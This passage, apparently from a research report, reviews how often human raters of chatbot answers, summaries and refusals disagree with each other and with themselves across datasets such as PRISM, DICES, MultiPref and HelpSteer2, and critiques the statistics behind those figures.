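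None of these datasets includes judgments of both summaries and refusals by the same people. The best available substitutes are the few in which one group of raters judged more than one kind of material.

### The nearest things to a crossed design

PRISM participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a chatbot should behave. Kirk and colleagues then asked them to hold six conversations with chatbots on a purpose-built website, two of each of three types. Participants picked the type before writing their opening message. They could talk about anything in an unguided conversation, raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family, in a values-guided one, and chose something that people around them would disagree about in a controversy-guided one.

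Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The website recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't try to match their earlier scores. Only the top-rated model continued the conversation, and at each later turn it gave two versions of its reply, both of which the participant rated. Conversations lasted 3.4 turns on average. Afterwards participants rated their chosen model on qualities such as fluency and safety, said how much each had mattered to their choice, and wrote a comment on the conversation. The session took about 70 minutes.

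The instructions changed what people talked about. Unguided conversations tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture; values-guided ones towards relationships, job searches and religion; and controversy-guided ones towards abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict. A researcher can therefore ask whether someone who marks down long answers about recipes also marks down long answers about abortion. Some participants didn't complete the quota, so Kirk and colleagues also released a balanced subset of 1,246 people who had equal numbers of each type of conversation.

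PRISM still lacks a crossed design, because participants wrote their own questions. If Ana gives low scores in her controversial conversations, she may be a harsh judge of controversial answers, or she may have asked questions that chatbots handle badly. Comparing her scores for different answers to the same question removes much of this problem, but it also removes information about her overall strictness, as pairwise choices do. Kirk and colleagues did find some overlap between participants' questions, including near-identical messages from seven religious and seven irreligious participants asking whether God exists, but such clusters cover only a small part of the data.

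PRISM also has very few scores per person. Two conversations of one type produce at most eight scores from the opening turns, and the later scores compare two replies from the same model, which tend to be similar. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, so PRISM is poorly suited to studying preferences for long, careful advice. The controversial conversations are about opinions, and a clumsy answer about abortion hurts few people compared with a wrong drug dose.

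In DICES, Aroyo and colleagues had every rater judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Experts sorted the conversations by topic and by how harmful they were, from benign banter to extreme. Based on the reported topic percentages, each rater judged roughly 77 conversations on racial topics, 49 on politics and 25 on medicine. That is enough to examine whether people who are strict about political content are also strict about medical content. The data can't show whether people who are strict when judging summaries are also strict about safety, because the raters' task was always to find harm.

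In CoVal, OpenAI wrote all the questions, and each participant assessed about 18 of them on average. Participants ranked four answers by their own preferences, then again by what would be best for the world, which separates two motives that an ordinary comparison mixes. They also said how much a wrong answer would matter, choosing "serious impact if wrong" in half of the assessments and no meaningful harm in 9%.

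People often disagree about how high the stakes are. Four of 14 participants said a good answer on whether people should stop eating beef was very important, 8 said somewhat important and 2 said not important. A researcher could use these ratings to compare how the same person judges questions she considers important and questions she doesn't. The comparison would cover a narrow range of stakes, though, because OpenAI chose nearly all the questions for being contentious or sensitive.

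MultiPref asked raters which of two answers was better overall, and also which was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. It had 227 raters and four ratings per pair, so each rater judged about 184 pairs on average. But these judgments all concern the same two answers and appear on the same form, so a rater who has just decided that she likes answer A may tick A for harmlessness too. That would produce the kind of inflated correlation that Campbell and Fiske found in schoolchildren's ratings.

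### Two ways to measure agreement

Researchers report agreement either as a plain percentage or as a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The most common such score for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p* with subscript *o* is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and *p* with subscript *e* is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept their usual proportions of each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

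Suppose Ana and Ben compare 100 pairs of summaries. Each picks the left-hand summary half the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. They would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. They then check 100 medical answers. Each marks 90 as safe, and they again agree on 80. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11.

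Ana and Ben's percentage agreement is the same on the summaries and the medical answers, so by that measure the first task predicts the second perfectly. Their kappa is much lower on the medical task because each flagged ten answers as unsafe, but none in common. Both figures are correct. A team needs the percentage to estimate how often it will have to settle a dispute, and kappa to decide whether to trust anyone's warnings.

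Like the reliability coefficients in the previous section, kappa rises when items differ more from each other, even if raters disagree just as much about each one. HelpSteer2 (Wang et al.) reports a final kappa of 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence, but its published figures imply that raters' scores were no further apart for coherence than for helpfulness. Coherence has a lower kappa because nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and the scores varied about half as much as those for helpfulness. This version of kappa depends on the average squared gap between raters divided by the gap expected from chance, which is twice the variance of the scores.

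For pairwise choices in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so percent agreement is simple to convert to kappa. The 72% agreement among OpenAI's labellers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44. Safety verdicts have no fixed conversion, so comparing them with pairwise choices requires the raw counts.

### What the collectors put in and took out

Agreement also depends on which answers the collectors show raters. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the answers in Community Alignment differ, because they had found that when a model generates four answers independently, at least one reflects traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a single model for four answers representing diverse values, this rose to 60%. For example, if someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, four independently generated answers might all offer secular comfort, and religious and secular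 raters would have little to disagree about. If one answer mentions faith, the same question may divide them. A high disagreement rate in Community Alignment therefore partly reflects its design and is weak evidence of how often people would disagree over ordinary chatbot answers.

DICES has a similar problem. All its conversations came from people trying to make a chatbot misbehave, and Aroyo and colleagues drew half of them from those already labelled unsafe. Real users produce far fewer such conversations, so neither the percentage nor the kappa from DICES applies directly to everyday chatbot use.

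*ResponseRank* gives some evidence that MultiPref's raters disagree more over close pairs than clear ones, as the raters of the OpenAI summaries did. Training a reward model to treat pairs with more agreement among the four raters as clearer wins improved its score on a standard benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. This shouldn't have helped if agreement were unrelated to the strength of people's preferences.

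Collectors also remove disagreement after the ratings are in. In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness started at 0.47. It rose to 0.71 with the help of clearer guidelines, but also because the team kept only the three raters who agreed most on each item and dropped people who often disagreed with others. Removing items on which raters still differed by more than 2 points brought it to 0.79. In total, Wang and colleagues and their contractor discarded about half of the ratings, so the final figure mostly reflects the filtering. The filtering also targets people with unusual opinions, whose behaviour on other tasks matters most for this report's question.

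Even sensible quality checks can make raters look more alike in strictness than they are. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters, some for working too fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. Someone who gave 350 identical answers probably wasn't reading, but a few of these raters may have sincerely thought that nothing in the set was unsafe.

### Four datasets side by side

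*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) applies one procedure to four datasets, which looks like what the task-rate claim needs. The paper's main aim is a way of ranking AI systems so that the rankings stay similar when the raters change, but it also reports rater agreement. In MT-Bench, people compare chatbots' answers to test questions. In QAGS they check news summaries for factual errors, in MSLR they grade summaries of medical research, and in ConvAbuse they rate how abusive a conversation with a chatbot is.

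| Dataset | Raters | Ratings per item | Pairs of raters who agree | Items with no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 65 | 7.0 | 53.0% | 16.6% |
| QAGS | 169 | 3.0 | 77.1% | 65.6% |
| MSLR | 2 | 2.0 | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| ConvAbuse | 8 | 3.3 | 84.4% | 78.4% |

People seem to agree more about abuse than about ordinary chatbot answers, but most of that difference could come from the method, so it may not mean that disagreement falls as the stakes rise.

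The last column depends heavily on the number of raters. With two raters, as in MSLR, unanimity and pairwise agreement are the same. Suppose each rater independently gives the usual answer to a yes-or-no question 87% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 77% of items and three will be unanimous on 66%, almost exactly the QAGS figures. Seven raters with the same 87% rate would be unanimous on only 38%.

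The MT-Bench figures have a more serious problem. Bonagiri and colleagues needed a label for each answer, but MT-Bench records comparisons between answers, so they counted a win as "correct", a tie as "partial" and a loss as "incorrect". A middling answer can beat a weak model's answer and lose to a strong one's. If different raters judged those two comparisons, the converted data show one calling the answer correct and the other calling it incorrect, even if they would have agreed on both comparisons. Bonagiri and colleagues tested several conversions and found that the ranking of the models barely changed. This supports their use of the data, but the 53% figure still doesn't measure how often people disagree.

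ConvAbuse raters used five levels of severity. Bonagiri and colleagues reduced these to three by merging "not abusive" with "ambiguous" and the two worst levels with each other, which hides disagreement within each pair. Most conversations weren't abusive, and judging by the average scores, two people who answered at random in the same proportions would agree about 60% of the time or more, so the 84.4% agreement is less impressive than it looks. MSLR, the only medical dataset of the four, has just 39 items, so the 95% interval around its 69.2% agreement runs from about 55% to 84%. That range is compatible with almost any relationship between stakes and disagreement.

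### The same 720 items in two formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) held the items and raters fixed while changing the format, which none of these comparisons does. They took 720 items from comparison data released by the AI company Anthropic, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies. The raters were 33 computer science graduate students, who had an hour's training but deliberately vague instructions about what "quality" meant. Two students judged each item, and each did so in both formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they scored single replies from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies, chose one or neither, and said how much better their choice was.

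Overall agreement was similar in the two formats. When the researchers turned the single scores into preferences, the two students agreed on 54% of items (kappa 0.38), compared with 59% (kappa 0.40) when they chose directly.

The individual answers were much less alike. A student's choice matched the preference implied by that student's scores only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed within one format. The gap is wider in kappa, at 0.50 against 0.40. Many mismatches involved ties. For example, a student might give both replies a 4 but still prefer one when they appear together. Students reversed their preference between formats in only 12% of cases.

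The evidence is weakest for the claim that the same items divide raters from one format to another. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the gap between the two students' answers on each item correlated at only 0.2 between formats. The sets of items with the largest gaps in each format overlapped by only about a quarter. They concluded that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

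That conclusion is probably too strong. No student repeated an item in the same format, so some of the inconsistency may be variation between occasions that would have appeared even if the format had stayed the same. Ignoring who gave the higher score also weakens the correlation. If the signed gaps between two raters correlated at 0.5 and followed a bell curve, the unsigned gaps would correlate at only about 0.22. With two raters per item, we should expect a low correlation even if a fair amount of disagreement carries over.

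The result still matters for the team. If a new format can change the list of contested items this much when the same people judge the same replies, a detector trained on scored summaries will have trouble with pairwise refusals even if the stakes are the same.

### Which claims each dataset can test

For the task-rate claim, comparing disagreement rates across the nine datasets would mostly reflect differences in their formats and filters, so comparisons within one dataset are safer. Researchers can compare rates between topics or levels of harm in DICES, between helpfulness and harmlessness in MultiPref, between more and less important questions in CoVal, and between topics in the Community Alignment items that many people rated. They can also compare POPQUORN's four tasks if the formats can be matched. The OpenAI summaries, HelpSteer2 and HealthBench each provide a rate for only one domain.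 PRISM provides no disagreement rate because only one person rated each answer.

For the person claim, PRISM is the best dataset for testing whether tastes carry over from everyday topics to controversial ones. DICES is the best for testing whether strictness carries over between kinds of harm, and CoVal is the best for testing whether people judge differently when they think more is at stake. MultiPref can be used to test the link between helpfulness and harmlessness, subject to the caution about shared forms. Community Alignment has many conversations per person and could be used if they cover varied enough topics. POPQUORN could be used if some people did more than one task. The OpenAI summaries, HelpSteer2 and HealthBench can't be used to test a link between domains.

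The claim about groups is easier to test because it doesn't require the same people to have rated both kinds of task. PRISM, Community Alignment, CoVal, POPQUORN and DICES all have raters from several demographic groups. A researcher could estimate the gap between older and younger Americans' politeness ratings in POPQUORN and compare it with the age gap in safety ratings in DICES. MultiPref allows only a comparison between crowdworkers and graduates in the relevant subject. The other three datasets are of little use for testing this claim.

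Testing the item claim requires several ratings per item in both domains, but not rater codes. The team could train a detector of contested items on MultiPref and test it on CoVal, DICES or HealthBench. The heavily rated part of Community Alignment would suit either training or testing, and any POPQUORN task with enough ratings per item would also work. HelpSteer2 is a poor choice for training because the filter removed its most contested answers, and PRISM is unusable for the reason given earlier. The team couldn't use most of the original 64,832 OpenAI summary comparisons, because only a small share have judgments from several labellers.

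## How often do raters disagree with themselves?

OpenAI's labellers disagreed on 28% of the summary comparisons they shared, but nobody knows how often a labeller would have disagreed with her own earlier answer. Suppose she would have changed 20% of her answers on another day. Since only occasion noise makes her disagree with herself, it would account for 20 of the 28 percentage points, or 71% of the disagreement between labellers. Lasting differences between people would account for the other 8 points.

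The team needs to know how often raters disagree with themselves before it looks for a link between disagreement on summaries and disagreement on refusals. Unstable answers make raters look more divided than they are, and they lower reliability, which makes real links harder to detect. If raters are also less stable on one task than on the other, the two disagreement rates could differ even though lasting differences between raters are equally large on both.

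### Answers without preferences

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't record a preference at all. It borrows two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions barely correlated from one survey to the next. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording or order can change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues think constructed preferences, unlike non-attitudes, carry some information about what a person cares about.

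Researchers looked for people who had rated two similar prompts, in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm in requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical prompts. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, because nobody there rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

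The researchers then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which someone had given different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these by asking, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, such as one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another 14 looked like constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. Four were measurement artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question. The last seemed to be a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

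In PluriHarms, one rater gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

### Problems with the percentages

Neither percentage measures how often raters disagree with themselves. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, which supply 392 of the observations, Ghafouri and colleagues consider one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, they expected raters to score a request about winning the trust of children under 12 as worse than a similar request about teenagers, but someone who scored it 20 points worse still counted towards the 35.7%.

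On the three pairs that the researchers consider equivalent, 29.2% of the gaps were over 15 points and 16.7% were over 30. Wording may matter even in these pairs. Raters gave the first reactor prompt an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, so as a group they found the first more harmful. This shows that wording affects judgments, but a shift that many raters share doesn't mean each of them is erratic.

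The researchers selected the 44 PRISM repeats because their scores differed, and they don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores, so these examples don't show how often raters disagree with themselves. The 19.9% figure doesn't show this either, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. Some of the 44 may not show a change over time, because the paired replies in PRISM's later turns could sometimes have been identical.

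When Ghafouri and colleagues used a wider pool of PRISM pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent, which makes PRISM raters look less consistent than PluriHarms raters instead of more. But the wider pool probably consists mostly of different answers to the same message, which people ought to score differently. Most of PRISM's 8,011 conversations began with four answers to one message. Four answers make six pairs, so there are up to about 48,000 such pairs, close to the 43,933 in the pool. The paper's statement that a typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs seems to depend on this pool too.

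### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings (r = −0.65). They measured consistency here without having raters score the same prompt twice. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the person's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's scores drawn at random. They treat a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The half of the raters with lower ratios scored prompts about 13 points higher on average than the other half.

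But a perfectly consistent person can have a high ratio. Suppose a dataset has ten prompts on one theme, ranging from mild to severe, and ten others that are all harmless. A strict rater gives 100 to everything in the theme and 0 to everything else. Her scores don't vary within the theme, so her ratio is 0. A lenient rater gives 100 to the five worst prompts and 0 to the rest. His ratio is about 1.4, even though he would give the same scores tomorrow. Her average score is 50 and his is 25, so the ratio falls as the average rises, even though both raters are consistent. Some of the −0.65 could arise this way, but estimating how much would require a simulation with the real prompts.

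The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. The majority label changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the half of raters with lower ratios, and on 11 when they drew only from the half with higher ratios. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of labels, but that figure seems to add the 17 and the 11 together. If so, the filter flipped about 11%. And if the ratio mostly picks out lenient people, the filter discards differences in preference as if they were noise.

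Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over many ratings won't remove all inconsistency, because some of it is systematic. The reactor prompts support this. They respond to the suggestion that better noise models could handle the problem by arguing that different failures need different treatment, because a non-attitude should be thrown out while a constructed preference is informative if the wording stays fixed. They add that standard models are poorly suited to noise that leans towards lower harm ratings, but this claim depends on the doubtful correlation.

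Another objection is that raters weren't paying attention. The researchers respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. This response is less convincing for greetings, where a bored rater and a rater with no preference would behave the same way. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 job. They accept that human feedback may become less important to training, and that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models.

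### The same words, read and heard

If people construct preferences on the spot, the way they encounter an answer should affect what they think of it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 innocuous exchanges from PRISM, each with two possible answers. One group of people read the answers and another heard a synthetic voice speak them, with about nine people rating each answer in each format. The two groups' average ratings favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 exchanges, about as many as expected by chance.

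Average ratings were fairly reliable within each format (0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio), but a single person's ratings were not (0.24 and 0.31). Those figures describe differences among all 200 answers. The gap between two answers to the same prompt is harder to measure, so two groups of readers might also have picked different winners fairly often. Better evidence for an effect of format is that switching from text to audio changed this gap by amounts that varied across prompts more than chance would explain. Length also raised an answer's ratings less in audio than in text.

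Different people read and listened to the answers in the study, so it couldn't show raters disagreeing with themselves. The results do mean that a rater's preference between two everyday answers may depend partly on whether the rater reads or hears them.

### Asking again

Other studies put the same question to the same people more than once. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other didn't. Ten of them judged some pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance. People could answer "about the same" the second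 time, so not all of the other 24 cases were reversals.

Raters are more consistent on other low-stakes judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, when raters repeated their ratings of how similar two responses were, no one's rating changed by more than one point on the five-point scale.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a comparison across domains. The same 16 crowdworkers did four labelling tasks and repeated them after two weeks. They judged whether text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything. Each task had 50 items, which the researchers picked because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

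Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied a decision with much more at stake. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, they asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies described patients by five features, such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. The researchers repeated six choices twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to recognise. The 52 people in the analysis gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three choices where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on three that divided people.

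These last figures aren't comparable with the 68%, because someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give two matching answers less often than that. Accounting for how much people varied, two answers from the same person to the same divisive kidney choice matched about 80% of the time. The table uses this converted figure, and its last column divides self-disagreement by disagreement between people, as in the OpenAI labeller example.

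| Task | Same person, asked again | Two different people | Share of disagreement due to instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 74.4% agree | 68.3% agree | 81% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Whether a sentence follows | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Whether a word refers | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |
| Divisive kidney choices | about 79–82% | about 50–60% | about 41–46% |

Most of the disagreement about offensiveness in this small sample comes from people who would change their own answers. Another task could predict at most the remaining fifth. Over half of the disagreement about kidney patients is lasting, so there is more for another task to predict. The comparison is rough because the kidney study used different people and reduced each patient to a short list of facts, which may be easier to judge consistently than a paragraph of text. People who answer hundreds of such questions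 may also start to follow a rule.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Between 6 and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the choice. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 8 to 20% of people changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more.

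### Stakes or close calls?

None of this evidence, including the four labelling tasks, shows that people's answers are less stable when more is at stake. People changed their answers less often about offensiveness than about sentiment, but the sentiment task gave them more ways to change an answer because it had three possible labels instead of two. The only statistically clear difference in stability was between sentiment and the pronoun-like words.

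How close the options are seems to matter more than the stakes. All six repeated kidney choices concerned life and death, yet people almost always gave the same answer on three of them. For the other three, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. People whose two scores were further apart gave more stable answers (r = 0.43). Refusals probably work similarly. A rater may judge a request for nerve gas the same way every time but change their mind about a request for advice on picking locks. Developers most need ratings for borderline requests like the one about locks.

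The reasons for wavering may differ, though. Someone who scores a greeting at 10 and then at 100 probably has no reason to prefer either score, while someone who hesitates between two patients has conflicting reasons. On the divisive kidney choices, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues found non-attitudes only in generic and factual exchanges, which is consistent with this difference. But they used the type of content to help decide what counted as a non-attitude, and only four of their 44 cases involved contested values.

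Keswani and colleagues found signs that some instability is change rather than noise. Many people came to rely more on the one or two features they cared about most, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what they thought. Others kept shifting the weight they gave to each feature. The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their weights than for people who were stable in both. The models also tended to get worse over time for the unstable group.

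If refusal ratings behave like this, the team can't use the summary ratings to estimate how unstable the refusal ratings will be. The team would have to have people rate some borderline refusals a second time, and ask those who changed their answers why.

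## What do people disagree about in summaries, style and everyday answers?

Whether summary ratings can predict anything about refusals depends partly on what people disagree about. The team won't learn much about refusals from a rater's dislike of bullet points, but it might from a rater's habit of reading vague questions charitably.

### Summaries

In OpenAI's first attempt to train a summariser on human choices, its labellers and researchers disagreed about how good the summaries were. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model had mostly learned to copy, and took whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. Copying helped keep 26 of 30 summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues later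 wrote that the researchers had thought the copied summaries fairly poor. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests that the labellers may have looked for complete information and ignored how well the summary condensed it.

For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers a ranked list of qualities, with the essence of the post at the top and style at the bottom. They corrected labellers' practice answers and kept the people who agreed with them well enough. On one subset of comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference could be chance. The 72% agreement among labellers was therefore measured after training had removed much of the original disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement is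 probably about length, since the researchers called the trade-off between a short summary and a full one arbitrary.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reanalysed the same data and argue that agreement depends mostly on how much two summaries differ in quality. In one of their examples, the 22 votes split 11–11 between two summaries containing the same question, whether a road trip should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new. In another, all 22 votes went to a summary that made it clear the writer is dating a married man who still lives with his wife, rather than to a muddled one.

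The examples are persuasive, but Gooding and Mansoor had no separate measure of quality. An 11–11 split could come from 22 people who barely care, or from 11 who want the route mentioned and 11 who think it wastes space. The researchers also trained a reward model on the 2,000 comparisons with the least agreement. Its scores barely correlated with experts' coherence ratings (a rank correlation of −0.13, compared with 0.54 for a model trained on a range of agreement levels). This doesn't show whether the raters were indifferent or divided, because a pooled model can't distinguish the two. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about anonymous two-way choices in general.

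### Ten causes of disagreement over chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of what people disagree about in everyday answers. With support from the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they released the individual judgments behind the merged labels. They also restored the most disputed HelpSteer2 items, which the original release had left out, bringing that dataset to about 12,000 pairs.

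MultiPref's raters said whether they slightly or significantly preferred an answer. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, so the researchers subtracted one score from the other and counted a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of those preferences was significant. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged, or a little over 30% of the two datasets combined. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, there were significant preferences for both answers.

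The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. Three of them then independently labelled 50 more pairs and agreed moderately well on the causes (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). The columns below add up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
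| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken answers | 14% | 24% |

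Some requests are unclear. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model described itself in the first person as robust and scalable. In the other, it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and a rater's choice depends on which one they had in mind.

In an example of disagreement over style, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In an example involving an error, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain mathematical group, and one answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know what the sieve does may well prefer that answer. Other raters may notice a mistake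 but disagree about how much it matters.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements reflect individual preferences, and Xu and colleagues infer that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25%. Both conclusions go further than the evidence. The error class covers mistakes in the answers, but not a rater's misclick or lapse of attention, which can't be identified from the text. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the raters for their reasons or having them judge the pairs again. They also labelled only diverging pairs. If 40% of the pairs that everyone agreed on also differed noticeably in length, length would be a common feature of the data and not necessarily a cause of disagreement.

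### Refusals in an everyday dataset

The refusal class matters most to the team because it shows that people disagree about safety even in data made up mostly of ordinary requests. In one pair, a user asked for concepts for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One model refused, and the other called the question fascinating and began to help. In another pair, a user asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One model replied that there were none, and the other started to list some.

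Unlike disputes about style, disputes about refusals depend on which prompts a dataset includes. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, but safety came up in 16% of the diverging pairs from MultiPref and in none of those from HelpSteer2. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which people wrote to draw out bad answers. HelpSteer2 gave people little opportunity to disagree about safety, so a team that looked only at that dataset could easily conclude that people agree about it.

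Most of the refusal disputes in MultiPref were also about how to refuse. Pairs in which both answers refused were four times as common as pairs in which only one did. For example, when a user asked why Latinos are privileged, one answer said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologised and said the assumption was wrong. Raters who disagree here may both want the model to reject the premise and differ only over how bluntly. This is close to a dispute about style, so counting every disagreement that involves a refusal would overstate how divided people are over what a model should refuse.

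Opinions may be more extreme when one answer complies and another refuses. Zhang and colleagues used a model trained on HelpSteer2's individual scores to search WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, for prompts whose answers would attract both the lowest and the highest scores. Of the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, 21 (42%) involved one answer that complied and another that refused, and 8 involved unclear requests. A medium-length answer might satisfy both sides of the necklace dispute, but a compromise between helping with the video game and declining to help is harder to write. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model predicted the disagreement and no group of people rated those answers.

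In all 21 of these cases, WildBench's AI judge preferred the answer that complied. Developers who replace human raters with such a judge would not see the disagreement.

### Length and format

People bring up length without prompting. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues detected praise for detail from 32% of participants and for brevity from 12%, while only 3% complained about refusals or evasive answers.

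Some apparent disagreement about length may arise because raters read different amounts of a long answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared answers to everyday requests, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. The researchers blurred the text except where a person pointed the mouse, so they could see what each person read. People were more likely to skip the later parts of answers. Raters agreed less when they read for longer, which fits the idea that close pairs are hard to decide, but agreed more when they went back to reread an answer.

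In large collections of votes, people on average slightly prefer formatted answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers. After accounting for length, vocabulary and which model wrote the answer, a typical difference in the use of bold text (one standard deviation) went with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 53%. For lists, the odds were 1.7% higher, which could be due to chance. These averages don't measure how much voters disagree.

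The setting may also change what people reward. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find which features people favour in a dataset without listing the features beforehand. They found that Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while raters in PRISM and in Anthropic's comparison data prefer answers without them. Users of LMArena, another public voting site, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The datasets differ in both people and purpose, so it isn't clear whether Reddit attracts people who like jokes or whether the same people would mark a joke down when paid to rate a chatbot.

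### Taste in creative writing

Disagreement can be very high when nothing is at stake. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to each read 100 pairs of passages and choose the one they preferred in each pair. The passages were about 150 words long and came from novels, poems, online stories and AI models. Three people judged each pair, and their average kappa was 0.14, ranging from −0.02 to 0.38 across the groups of three. With two options, a kappa of 0.14 means that two readers agreed roughly 57% of the time, well below the 72% for OpenAI's summaries.

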